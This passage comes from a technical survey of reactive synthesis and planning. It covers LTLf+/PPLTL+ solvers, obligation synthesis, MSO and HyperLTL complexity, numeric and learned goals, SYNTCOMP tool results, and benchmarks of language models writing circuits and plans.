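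Deterministic automata are also useful when outcomes are random, because a nondeterministic automaton's guesses about the future would interfere with the probabilities. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies both languages to Markov decision processes, which are planning problems where the probability of each outcome is known.

### The first solvers

Hausmann and colleagues implemented the first synthesis tool for the two extended languages, LydiaSyft+, in 2025. They compared two ways of solving the game. The simpler one treats every part of the goal as a statement about what happens infinitely often. The other, which they call a Manna-Pnueli game, uses the fact that guarantee and safety goals stay settled once they are settled, as when the courier delivers the parcel or enters the office. The game therefore splits into smaller games, one for each combination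 of settled parts, and play can move between them in only one direction. A solver can start with the games that play cannot leave and work backwards.

If a formula has k recurrence and persistence parts and d guarantee and safety parts, the exponent in the worst-case time bound grows with k + d for the simple method and only with k for the second method. With a limit of one hour per problem on a laptop, the second method was faster and solved more problems on a binary counter and on lists of conditional goals. The simple method solved substantially more problems on lists made up entirely of guarantee goals, where the second should have had its greatest advantage, so the worst-case bound was a poor guide to which method to use. The second method has to solve all the smaller games before it can report that a strategy exists, and on these lists each smaller game was hardly easier than the original.

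Hausmann and colleagues also explain why LTLf tools do better than a doubly exponential bound suggests. In practice, making the automaton for finite runs deterministic rarely causes trouble, and the deterministic automaton is often smaller than the nondeterministic one. A more common obstacle is the number of possible inputs and outputs at a single step. Twenty true-or-false signals give about a million combinations, so tools have to represent them symbolically instead of listing them.

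### Obligations

Two projects in 2026 focused on *obligations*, which combine guarantee and safety goals, as in "If the client pays, deliver the parcel, and never enter the office." Obligations exclude recurrence goals, such as "Keep coming back to the depot," and persistence goals.

An obligation has a deterministic automaton that is *weak*, meaning that every loop contains either only accepting states or only rejecting ones. The type of loop a play ends up in therefore decides the winner, and a solver doesn't need to track which states recur. De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*, show that once a solver has the automaton, it needs only a linear number of operations on sets of states. But the automaton for an LTLf+ obligation can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so their algorithms remain in 2EXPTIME. For PPLTL+ obligations,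 the bound drops to a single exponential.

They tested four ways of solving these games, with ten minutes per problem. Overall, performance was comparable to that of LTLf synthesis, so moving to infinite runs did not slow synthesis much. The only algorithm with a linear bound did comparatively poorly, because it first had to convert the automaton into a form that often grew too large. On the counter problem, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference, since building the automaton took most of the time. On the larger problems in one series, shrinking the automaton removed about 99% of its states but only about 12% of the bits needed to represent them, and running times hardly changed.

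*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary LTL formulas whose syntax shows that they are obligations. Its method, released in version 2.15 of the automata library Spot, builds the automaton and solves the game at the same time, so it can stop before the automaton is complete. Spot 2.15 translated 494 formulas from the literature into automata considerably faster than the previous version, and producing the smallest possible automaton took almost no extra time. Skipping the conversion to an explicit automaton gave a further speed-up on 108 specifications from the annual synthesis competition. The worst case is unchanged, because safety LTL consists entirely of obligations and its realizability problem is already 2EXPTIME-complete.

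How much these tools help depends on how common obligations are, and the published counts disagree. Both 2026 papers examine the 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1998. De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues count 25 obligations among them, while Duret-Lutz and colleagues count 40. In a second collection of 25 formulas, they count 13 and 16 respectively. Duret-Lutz and colleagues also found at least 262 obligations among the 959 distinct specifications in the competition's collection, or about 27%. This largest sample suggests that obligations are common in practice, but that many specifications written for synthesis tools still need recurrence or persistence.

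## Goal languages with unmanageable cost or no algorithm at all

For a single controller that sees all its inputs, synthesis for any LTL goal takes at most doubly exponential time. But LTL can't express goals that constrain only every second step of a run, compare one run with another, or compare a number with its value at the previous step. Allowing such goals can push the time beyond any fixed number of nested exponentials, or leave no algorithm at all. And if the courier must learn by trial how its world behaves, no learning method can offer the usual guarantees, even for the goal of reaching a room.

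### Quantifying over sets of steps

Suppose the courier must be in the depot at the first step, the third, the fifth and so on, and may be anywhere at the other steps. LTL can't express this goal. The formula "courier in depot, and *always* (courier in depot implies *next next* courier in depot)" is too strong, because a courier that is also in the depot at the second step would have to be there at the fourth, the sixth and so on.

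Monadic second-order logic (MSO), in which Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem, can express the goal that the robot is in the depot at every other step, starting with the first, by quantifying over sets of steps. The goal is met if there is a set E such that the first step is in E, each step is in E exactly when the next one isn't, and the robot is in the depot at every step in E. A deterministic automaton for this goal needs only three states, so the extra expressiveness adds almost no computation here. MSO takes much more computation when a formula alternates between "there is a set" and "for every set".

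Finkbeiner describes a translation into an automaton that follows the structure of the formula. For "there is a set E", the automaton guesses at each step whether that step belongs to E, which makes it nondeterministic but adds no states. "Not" requires an automaton that accepts exactly the runs the original rejects. Because the original accepts a run if any series of guesses works, the new automaton must check that every series fails, which can take exponentially more states.

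"For every set" means "there is no set for which the rest fails", so it brings in two uses of "not". For the formula "for every set X there is a set Y such that φ", the translation:

1. builds an automaton for φ;
2. lets it guess Y;
3. negates the result, which can add an exponential;
4. lets the new automaton guess X;
5. negates again, which can add another exponential.

The automaton can guess several sets at once, so consecutive quantifiers of the same kind need only one round of guessing. Each switch between existential and universal quantifiers puts another negation between two rounds. The height of the tower of exponentials therefore grows with the number of switches, which makes the translation nonelementary.

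Even a single negation can greatly increase the number of states an automaton needs. *A Curry-Howard Approach to Church's Synthesis* (2018) cites a family of goals that have automata with n + 2 states but whose negations need at least n! states. For n = 10, the number rises from 12 to at least 3,628,800. If a second negation increased it at the same rate, the number of states would have about 22 million digits.

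A cleverer translation wouldn't avoid this cost. According to *Computational Complexity of Ordered Sets*, the first proof of such a cost dates from May 1972 and concerns a weaker version of the logic in which all sets are finite. Any program that decides which formulas of this version are true takes, on infinitely many of them, more steps than a tower of twos whose height grows with the logarithm of the formula's length. The bound also applies to synthesis, because a formula that mentions no inputs or outputs is realizable exactly when it is true.

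In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit that decides every formula of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10^125 gates. It wouldn't fit in the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton. Most lower bounds describe how the resources needed grow with input length and leave open what happens on short inputs, but this one covers formulas that would fit in a paragraph. It applies to a circuit that handles all such formulas, and many individual formulas are easy, as the depot goal shows.

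### Goals that compare several runs

In *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (2019), Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues consider a system that records secret decisions and displays a public result. Nobody watching the display should learn anything about a decision until a "publish" signal arrives. When they gave an LTL synthesis tool only the functional requirements, it built a controller that changed the display as soon as a decision came in.

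No LTL formula can express the requirement that a controller keep a secret until publication. Suppose the secret is 0 or 1 and stays fixed, and compare three controllers. Before publication, the first always displays 0, the second always displays 1, and the third displays the secret. Only the third reveals anything, but it behaves just like the first when the secret is 0 and just like the second when the secret is 1. An LTL formula applies to each run separately, so any formula that permits the first two controllers also permits the third.

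HyperLTL adds quantifiers over runs. The secrecy goal then requires any two runs to display the same thing up to and including the first step at which either publishes. With this requirement added, Finkbeiner and colleagues' tool found a controller that remembers the decision and displays it only after a "publish" signal.

HyperLTL synthesis is undecidable. To prove this, Finkbeiner and colleagues use goals that restrict what an output may depend on. For example, a controller might see two inputs, a and b, and set two outputs, c and d. The goal can require that for every two runs, c stays the same on both until a differs, so c can depend only on a. A similar condition makes d depend only on b. The controller must then act like two separate processors that each see only their own input, which Pnueli and Rosner proved undecidable. In their problem, the system's wiring hides inputs from the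 processors, while here the goal imposes the restriction on a controller that sees both inputs.

Whether synthesis remains decidable depends on the quantifiers over runs:

| Quantifiers over runs | Example | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Only "some run" | Some run delivers both parcels | PSPACE-complete |
| One "every run" | Any LTL goal | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| "Some run", any number of times, then one "every run" | Some run is at least as fast as every other | Decidable in triply exponential time |
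| Two or more "every run" | Secrecy until publication | Undecidable in general |
| "Every run", then "some run" | For every run, some run looks the same but has a different secret | Undecidable, even with one of each |

Finkbeiner and colleagues proved the last result using Post's correspondence problem. In this problem, each domino has one string on top and one below, and the task is to decide whether copies of the given dominoes can form a row that reads the same along the top and bottom. No algorithm can do this for every set of dominoes.

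Synthesis is decidable for one group of goals with two or more "every run" quantifiers. In this group, the outputs can be ordered so that each may depend on everything the previous one may depend on. For example, output c might depend on a, and output d on both a and b. These goals correspond to distributed systems without information forks. Even then, the synthesis algorithm Finkbeiner describes for such systems has nonelementary complexity in the number of processes.

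Synthesis becomes even harder when a goal language combines quantifiers over runs with quantifiers over sets of steps. *Realizing Omega-regular Hyperproperties* (2021) shows that a single "every run" quantifier is then enough to make the problem undecidable, if the formula also switches from "for every set" to "there is a set".

A tool can still check whether a given finite-state controller meets a HyperLTL goal. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) describes two ways to use such checks. The tool can search through ever larger controllers, as in distributed synthesis. Alternatively, the designer can supply the controller's state graph and restrict the tool to removing transitions from it, which makes the problem decidable.

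Finkbeiner and colleagues' tool takes the first approach for goals that use only "every run", and searches for proofs of impossibility at the same time. In one test, an arbiter had to treat two clients alike, so that swapping their requests would swap their grants. The tool reported that this was impossible. If both clients make the same requests at every step, swapping the requests changes nothing, so the clients must receive the same grants. But the arbiter must never serve both at once, and it must eventually serve each. After the designers added an input that breaks ties, the tool found a solution.

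### Goals that compare numbers at different times

In *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)*, Winkler (2025) studies goals whose variables can hold numbers. *Lookback* lets a formula use a variable's value from the previous step. In one example, Alice runs a computing job in the cloud for several days. Each day the cloud determines the amount x the job uses, and then Alice sets a limit y. She is taking tomorrow off, so today's limit must exceed tomorrow's use. She assumes use is never negative and rises by at most 2 per day.

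Winkler's procedure first builds a finite automaton for the formula, treating each comparison as a true-or-false condition. It then works backwards from acceptance. In round k, it computes a formula for each automaton state, describing the numbers from which Alice can win within k steps. After one round, the formula for the second day is "y > x + 2, or x < −2", where x and y are the values from the day before. The case x < −2 can't occur if the assumption holds. After two rounds, the formula for the first day is "true", so Alice has a winning strategy, which is to set any limit more than 2 above today's use.

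With true-or-false variables, a backward search like this must stop because there are only finitely many states to add. With numeric variables, there can be infinitely many states, and the formulas may keep changing forever. Winkler proves that any strategy the procedure returns is correct. If some strategy always succeeds within a fixed number of steps, the procedure finds one.

Some goals have a strategy but no fixed limit on the number of steps it takes. Suppose the environment picks a whole number u at the start, and a counter x then rises from 0 by one each step. The agent must copy u into y, keep it there, and reach a step where x equals y. Copying u and waiting is enough, but the wait can be arbitrarily long. After any finite number of rounds, the procedure covers only some of the numbers the environment might pick.

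The general problem is undecidable, so every other procedure must also fail on some inputs. Winkler cites a proof that it is undecidable even over the integers without arithmetic, where variables can only be compared with each other and with constants. With the same comparisons over the rational numbers, the problem is decidable. One reason for the difference is that the gap between two integers can work as a counter, since an opponent can expose a jump of two or more by naming an integer in between. This check doesn't work over the rationals because there is always another number between any two of them.

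Whether a goal is achievable can also depend on whether the variables can take fractional values or only integers. Suppose that whenever x is below 2, the next y must be above 1, and whenever x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. If the environment chooses x = 1 and then x = 2, the agent's second y must be strictly between 1 and 2. The agent can choose 1.5 if fractions are allowed, but no integer works.

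Winkler's procedure solves four classes of goals completely, with some conditions on the underlying arithmetic:

- goals without lookback, which compare only values from the same step;
- goals over the rationals that only compare variables with each other and with constants;
- goals over the integers that use equality, remainders and comparisons with constants, but never ask which of two variables is larger;
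- goals in which chains of comparisons across time have a bounded length.

The last class includes "the price rises twice in a row" but not "the price keeps rising until it equals y". Winkler notes that many practical business processes belong to this class. The results cover what the procedure can decide but not how fast it would run, since Winkler left the implementation to future work.

Numbers can make planning undecidable even when the goal is only to reach a state and nobody opposes the planner. In 2002, Malte Helmert examined which kinds of numeric goals, preconditions and effects leave plan existence decidable, and found undecidability even under tight restrictions. A program with two counters can carry out any computation if it can add one, subtract one and test for zero. As in the hardness proof for ordinary planning, the program's instructions become actions, and the goal is the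 single fact that the program has halted. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the world in which the planner acts.

The goal can also be the only source of difficulty. Suppose a few variables start at zero, and each action increases one of them by 1 and can always be taken. If the goal can be a polynomial equation, a plan exists exactly when the equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. Even when a plan exists, it may have to be very long. The shortest plan for x² = 61(y + 1)² + 1 takes about two billion actions.

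### Goals in a world that must be learned

In all these problems, the planner starts with a full description of the world. In reinforcement learning, the courier knows which states and actions exist but not how likely each outcome is, so it has to learn by acting and observing the results. Theorists often ask for a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. For any small ε and δ the user chooses, the learned strategy's chance of success must be within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

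*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL goal has such a guarantee exactly when it has a fixed horizon, meaning that for some number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether it meets the goal. "Deliver the parcel within 100 steps" has a fixed horizon, but "deliver the parcel eventually" doesn't.

The counterexample uses two unmarked buttons in the depot. In one building, each press of button A takes the courier to the workshop with probability p, and each press of button B takes it to the office with probability p. If a press fails, the courier stays in the depot. It can never leave the workshop or the office, though it can restart from the depot while it is learning. In a second building, the buttons are swapped. If the courier knew which building it was in, it could keep pressing the right button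 and reach the workshop with probability 1, but it will never get there if it keeps pressing the wrong one.

Until a press has an effect, the courier's observations are the same in both buildings. If p is one in a million, there is about a 99% chance that 10,000 presses all do nothing, which leaves the courier guessing. Yang and colleagues show that any algorithm with the guarantee needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1.6 million samples when p is one in a million and 1.6 billion when it is one in a billion. Both buildings have three states and two actions whatever p is, so no sample limit based only on the number of states, the number of actions, ε and δ can be enough for every p.

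A deadline removes the problem. If the courier has only 100 presses and p is one in a million, even the right button gives at most a 0.01% chance of success, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. Without a deadline, a tiny difference in the probability per press can decide whether the courier is certain to succeed or certain to fail.

The same two buildings show that "never enter the office" can't be learned with a PAC guarantee either. Yang and colleagues adapted the construction to every LTL goal without a horizon. They also tested several published learning algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the algorithms needed more samples for good results as p fell.

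Reaching a state is the baseline for comparing how much computation planning takes, but even this goal has no PAC guarantee for learning unless there is a deadline. The limits on learning therefore differ from those on planning.

Later positive results assume that the learner knows more about the world. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the *recurrence time* T. Under any fixed strategy, the courier eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps the slowest strategy needs to visit every state in such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. In the two buildings, T grows as p shrinks.

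The algorithm treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as certain to succeed. The strategy that then looks best is either very close to optimal or likely to try one of these under-tried actions. The number of samples needed is polynomial in the inputs if T is counted as one of them.

Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The problem had 12 states and four actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Their formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, and it guarantees only that the success probability is within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes. Every strategy they saw it produce was optimal, so they suspect that the formula requires far more samples than necessary.

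If T is unknown, the learner can calculate an upper limit on T from the smallest transition probability in the world. In the grid, that probability is 0.2, which gives a limit of about 22 billion steps, compared with the true value of 19. Knowing the smallest probability is therefore enough for a guarantee, but the guarantee may be useless in practice.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, drop the assumption and prove a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm starts with a guess for the smallest probability and halves it at each stage, along with ε and δ. If the true value is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20 onwards. Eventually ε also becomes smaller than the gap between the best strategies and the next best. The failure probabilities of all the stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many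 stages fail. From some stage on, the algorithm therefore produces only optimal strategies. It can't detect when it has reached that stage, which depends on the unknown probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues prove this for the goal of reaching a state and explain that known translations extend it to LTL goals.

### Too slow, undecidable and unlearnable

These problems need different remedies. The algorithm for MSO synthesis always finishes in principle, but it is too slow in the worst case. A faster computer lets it solve slightly larger instances, and as with LTL, supplying a small deterministic automaton instead of a formula avoids the slow translation.

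No algorithm can answer every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs. A tool that tries larger and larger controllers may still settle many cases, but if it has found nothing after a month, the user may not know whether to stop or keep waiting.

When a goal is unlearnable in the PAC sense, the learner lacks information that no amount of computing power can replace. Someone who knows the probabilities in the two buildings can see at once which button to press. Yang and colleagues' positive result concerns only the number of samples needed, so a goal with a fixed horizon counts as learnable even if computing a good strategy from those samples would take far too long.

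## How solvers and reasoning models perform on these problems

An engineer can't predict from the 2EXPTIME bound on LTL synthesis how long a tool will take on a particular specification. The best evidence about how tools perform in practice comes from SYNTCOMP, an annual competition between reactive synthesis tools. Its 2025 LTL benchmarks contain nearly 1,600 specifications. In *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) ran four tools on them. All four solved 924 of the specifications in under ten seconds each, and no tool solved any of another 128 within thirty minutes.

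ltlsynt won the 2025 competition, solving 1,297 of 1,586 specifications (82%), according to *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of SemML came second with 1,295. Křetínský and colleagues attribute its second place to a trivially fixable crash on some new benchmarks. They give the time limit as 30 minutes per specification, while *Natural Synthesis* gives it as 60 minutes, with 160 gigabytes of memory. The organisers were due to present the next results at the SYNT workshop on 25 July 2026. The comparisons below all use some or all of the 2025 benchmarks.

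### How SemML 2.0 avoids building the whole automaton

SemML translates a formula into a deterministic parity automaton and then into a game, as is usual, but it tries to construct only the part of the automaton that matters. Suppose the courier must deliver parcel 1, keep returning to the depot, and ensure that the door eventually stays shut for good. SemML rewrites this goal as a combination of simple pieces, builds a small deterministic automaton for each, and runs them side by side. A further component adds the memory needed to turn the combined condition into priorities. Until the courier has delivered the parcel, the other two conditions can't decide the outcome, so SemML doesn't track them before then. For a goal of this shape, the shortcut reduces the extra component from two states to one, which halves the final automaton.

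Each state has a label describing what remains to be satisfied. SemML can compute a state's successors from its label alone, so it can build the automaton piece by piece. It explores a few states, checks whether either player can already win within them, and explores more if not. The full automaton may be doubly exponential in size, but a winning strategy often reaches only a small part of it.

The tool uses machine learning to choose where to explore first. It scores each possible move from the labels of the states it leads to, then compares the eight most promising moves in pairs. Version 2.0 removes the parts of a formula that the opponent controls before it scores the rest, because otherwise it could favor a move just for leaving a simple formula. For example, lighting a lamp may leave the courier needing only "door open" at the next step, but the stranger controls the door. Another model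 predicts which player's point of view to explore first, since the search finds an easy win quickly when it follows the player who has one. A poor prediction wastes time but can't produce a wrong answer, because the game solver still has to establish that the explored part is enough to win.

After a game is solved, each state may still have several safe moves. SemML uses a logic solver to choose the ones that let it merge as many states as possible, then converts the resulting machine into a circuit.

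| Tool | Realizability decided | State machines built | Circuits built | Average time for circuits, relative to SemML 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 | 1 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | Not supported | 1,273 | 5.6 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 | 2.6 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 | 3.9 |

The last column covers only specifications on which at least one tool needed more than 30 seconds. With better exploration and engineering, SemML decided 51 more specifications than its previous version, and with the whole new pipeline it produced 102 more circuits. Constructing a good circuit is hard even after the tool has solved the game, as with the AMBA arbiter for GR(1). When Křetínský and colleagues turned off the minimization that relies on the logic solver, SemML produced 1,392 circuits, but they were noticeably larger.

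### Splitting a specification into parts

Many specifications are long lists of small requirements, which a tool can sometimes handle separately. If one requirement concerns only the courier's lamp and another only its horn, a tool can synthesize a controller for each and run the two together, even if both read the same inputs. If either requirement is unrealizable, the whole specification is too, because the stranger's winning strategy against that requirement still works.

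Splitting a formula into independent parts can greatly reduce the bound on the size of the deterministic automaton, which is 2^(2^n) states for a formula of length n. For a formula of length 10, the bound is 2^1024 states. For two separate formulas of length 5, it is 2^32 states each, or about 4.3 billion. Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing published an algorithm in 2021 that finds such independent parts automatically.

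Splitting a specification fails when its requirements share outputs. An arbiter can satisfy "never grant both clients at once" by never granting anything, and it can satisfy "every request eventually gets a grant" by always granting both, but these two controllers can't be combined into one that satisfies both requirements. Assumptions can also make the parts depend on each other. A specification of the form "the assumptions imply guarantee 1 and guarantee 2" is equivalent to two implications joined by "and", but if the assumptions mention the system's outputs, controllers built separately for the two implications may still set those outputs differently.

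Once a circuit exists, its requirements can be checked separately, because a circuit satisfies a list of requirements exactly when it satisfies each one. *Natural Synthesis* therefore splits one large check into a check for each guarantee, each with all the assumptions. A failed check also identifies the guarantee that the circuit violates.

### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Checking a finished circuit, or model checking, is easier than synthesis even without splitting. Once the circuit is fixed, only the environment has choices, and the checker looks for a sequence of inputs that leads to a violation of the formula. This is the same problem as planning for a temporal goal in a predictable world, with the environment as the planner and a violation as its goal. Model checking is therefore PSPACE-complete, and a nondeterministic automaton is enough. For a formula of length 10, the automaton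 has about 2^10 states instead of 2^1024, and the checker works with that number multiplied by the number of states in the circuit.

The circuit may also be very small compared with the game. In one SYNTCOMP benchmark, the task is to build a detector that monitors 27 clients and signals whenever all of them have reported since its last signal. A state machine needs about 134 million states to do this, since it must distinguish almost all of the 2^27 possible sets of clients that have reported. But a circuit needs only 27 bits of memory, one per client, and an engineer can describe it in about twenty lines of code.

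A program that guesses the twenty lines and passes them to a model checker can skip building the automaton and solving the game. This works if a small correct circuit exists, the program can find it, and the check finishes in time.

### Reasoning models as guessers

Language models did badly in the first large test of this idea on SYNTCOMP. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) used 433 specifications that the competition labels realizable, with a limit of ten minutes for each. ltlsynt solved 396 of them, in under five seconds on average. GPT-5 got one attempt per specification, at a medium reasoning setting and with no feedback. It solved 229 when it wrote in the input language of a model checker and 150 when it had to list individual logic gates.

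Many of the model's failures had little to do with synthesis. In the gate-level format, 145 answers contained syntax errors, compared with 51 in the easier format. The remaining failures in the easier format were 72 attempts that used up the token budget, 40 circuits that violated the specification, and 41 that the model checker couldn't verify in time.

Schmitt and colleagues changed most of these conditions in May 2026. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at their highest reasoning settings, on all 1,586 specifications, after removing titles and comments that might give hints. For each specification:

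1. The model writes a circuit in Verilog, a standard hardware description language. If it judges the specification unrealizable, it instead writes an environment that defeats every possible system.
2. A conversion tool turns the Verilog into gates, and the model checker nuXmv tests the result against the specification, with limits of ten minutes and 32 gigabytes.
3. If the check finds a violation, the model receives the offending run and tries to repair its design, at most twice.

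| Model | Solved without feedback | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the benchmarks, 170 more than the competition's winner. SemML 2.0, the newest dedicated tool, solved 1,375 when it had to produce circuits, 92 fewer than GPT-5.5, though the two were run on different hardware with different time limits. GPT-5 had earlier solved 229 of the 433 specifications that Egolf and colleagues tried, or 53%. *Natural Synthesis* lists this score as 229 out of 1,586, which makes the success rate look like 14%.

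The models' lead was largest on hard instances. Schmitt and colleagues picked 57 families of specifications with an adjustable size, such as the number of clients, and set each to the largest size in the competition. ltlsynt and the old SemML each solved 19. Over three runs, Gemini solved an average of 38 and GPT-5.5 an average of 41.

Most of this ability depends on reasoning at length before answering. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 123 of the 1,586 specifications. It solved 911 with an average of about 1,000 reasoning tokens, and 1,392 with about 6,900. Recalling published answers would presumably not take so much reasoning, so memorization is unlikely to explain much of the score.

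GPT-5.5 left 119 specifications unsolved, but for a significant fraction of them it produced a design that nuXmv couldn't check in time. Some of those designs may be correct. Model checking is much easier than synthesis in theory, but here it had become the bottleneck.

The models did worse when the task was to write one design that works for any number of clients. This problem is undecidable, and so is checking a proposed answer. Schmitt and colleagues tested each design at various sizes up to the largest in the competition, so a design that passed could still fail at an untested size. With feedback, Gemini's designs passed for 38 of the 57 families. GPT-5.5's designs passed for about 36, and feedback did not improve its result.

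Schmitt and colleagues also replaced the 57 formal specifications with English descriptions. Gemini's designs satisfied the original formal specification in about 32 cases. Translations of the English into formal specifications were harder to assess. On average, about 13 still had syntax errors after three attempts, 9 were provably equivalent to the original, 9 were provably different, and the equivalence test timed out on the other 26. A translation that differs from the original isn't always wrong, because the English can be ambiguous.

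### Language models against classical planners

In planning, too, language models went from failure to rough parity with dedicated planners within a few years. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some had plans of more than a thousand steps. The models had to write out each plan in full without tools, and a separate program checked it. The classical planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per task.

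Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string to test how much the models relied on the meaning of words like "truck" and "drive". The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Solver | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
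| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks in either form. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the domains despite the random names, so experience with similar puzzles may have helped it there. But it lost a net seven tasks in those four domains and another net seven in the four it never recognized, so recognition can't explain its results.

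Worst-case complexity is a poor predictor of which domains are hard for a given solver. In Miconic, a lift can serve its passengers one at a time, so finding some plan takes polynomial time. All three planners solved all 45 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. Spanner is also easy in theory. A worker walks one way along a path, picks up single-use spanners, and has to tighten nuts at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, but LAMA solved only 15, probably because heuristics that ignore negative effects treat a used spanner as still usable. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, is PSPACE-complete, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of its tasks, about as many as in Rovers (16), where the planners solved between 28 and 34.

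In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the shortcut that Bylander described, putting every block on the table first. This doesn't give the shortest plans, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when a plan must be optimal. These planners also use far less computing power, typically solving a task within seconds on one processor core.

Other recent tests are less demanding or used weaker models. PlanBench is much easier than Corrêa and colleagues' set, with at most five blocks in its block-stacking tasks, compared with up to 477 in theirs. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of tasks from PlanBench on its own. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but reached 100% on three of the four domains when a team of agents worked through a formal description of the task.

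*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that the systems rarely recognized when a goal was unachievable, although the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and old, so stronger ones may do better. They may still struggle, though, because some unachievable goals probably have no short proof. A model can prove that an LTL specification is unrealizable by producing a winning strategy for the environment, and more than half of GPT-5.5's first-attempt successes (752 of 1,392) were of this kind. A planning task in a predictable world has no opponent whose strategy could serve as proof. If every unachievable goal had some other short proof that a program could check quickly, NP would equal PSPACE, which theorists don't expect.

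### Measuring cost against the size of the solution

Worst-case results may still be relevant despite success rates of around 90%. One argument is that the usual measure of complexity is based only on the length of the task description, and some tasks have very long solutions. Bäckström and Jonsson proposed padding each planning task with extra symbols in proportion to the length of its solution, then measuring complexity against the padded length.

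This can reverse the usual ranking. The thirty-variable binary counter has a plan of over a billion steps, so the padded task is also over a billion symbols long. Every step of the plan is forced, so a planner finishes in time roughly proportional to the padded length. The same is true of the tasks in the PSPACE-hardness proof. By contrast, Bylander's encoding of 3SAT has plans no longer than its list of variables. Padding hardly lengthens it, so it remains as hard as before. Padding leaves the difficulty of choosing between actions, which is closer to what people usually mean by a hard planning problem.

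Advocates of synthesis make a similar point about LTL. If the smallest correct system is enormous, an engineer working by hand couldn't build it either, so it seems fairer to compare the computation synthesis requires with the size of that system. Bounded synthesis, which Schewe and Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, applies this idea by searching for a system with at most k states and raising k until it finds one.

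The comparison depends on whether we measure size in states or gates, since the 27-client detector has a huge number of states but a tiny circuit. A program can search for a correct circuit by trying every circuit with one gate, then every circuit with two, and so on, checking each against the formula. It can reuse the same memory for each candidate, so the memory it needs is only polynomial in the combined size of the formula and the smallest correct circuit. The time can still be exponential in that size, but it is no longer doubly exponential.

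The same argument shows that guess-and-check can't always work. If every realizable LTL specification had a correct circuit of polynomial size, this program could decide realizability in polynomial memory, and therefore in exponential time, which the 2EXPTIME lower bound rules out. So some short specifications can be met only by circuits too large for any guesser to write down. For example, a circuit for the remembered-words goal with twenty-bit words has to store more than a million bits.

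### Who writes the benchmarks

People who submit a specification for an arbiter or a detector usually have a device in mind and expect a reasonable design to exist. Few would submit the encoded Turing machines that appear in hardness proofs. The benchmarks are therefore weighted toward specifications with small solutions, where partial exploration and guessing both work best. A score of 92% on SYNTCOMP estimates how often a method handles the kind of specification that people submit, but it is very weak evidence of how the method would perform on LTL formulas in general.

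The score also depends on how many easy cases the collection contains. SemML 2.0 decided realizability for 89% of the specifications and ltlsynt for 83%. Without the 924 specifications that every tool solved in seconds, the figures drop to 74% and 60%.

The 1,586 specifications are also not independent of one another. The detector appears in ten sizes, and many other benchmarks repeat one specification with different numbers of clients. Křetínský and colleagues found that a simple rule for ordering variables was a key factor in solving one entire family, so a single good idea can raise a tool's score by many instances. The benchmarks are also public, so language models may have seen them in training. Schmitt and colleagues removed comments and titles, but their detector example keeps signal names like "allFinished", and they ran no test with random names like the one for planning.

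The way benchmarks are selected may also make them harder than everyday work. Contributors to a competition have a reason to enlarge their examples until the tools begin to fail, whereas an engineer may need an arbiter for only four clients.

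## Whether a general-purpose searcher must narrow the goals it accepts

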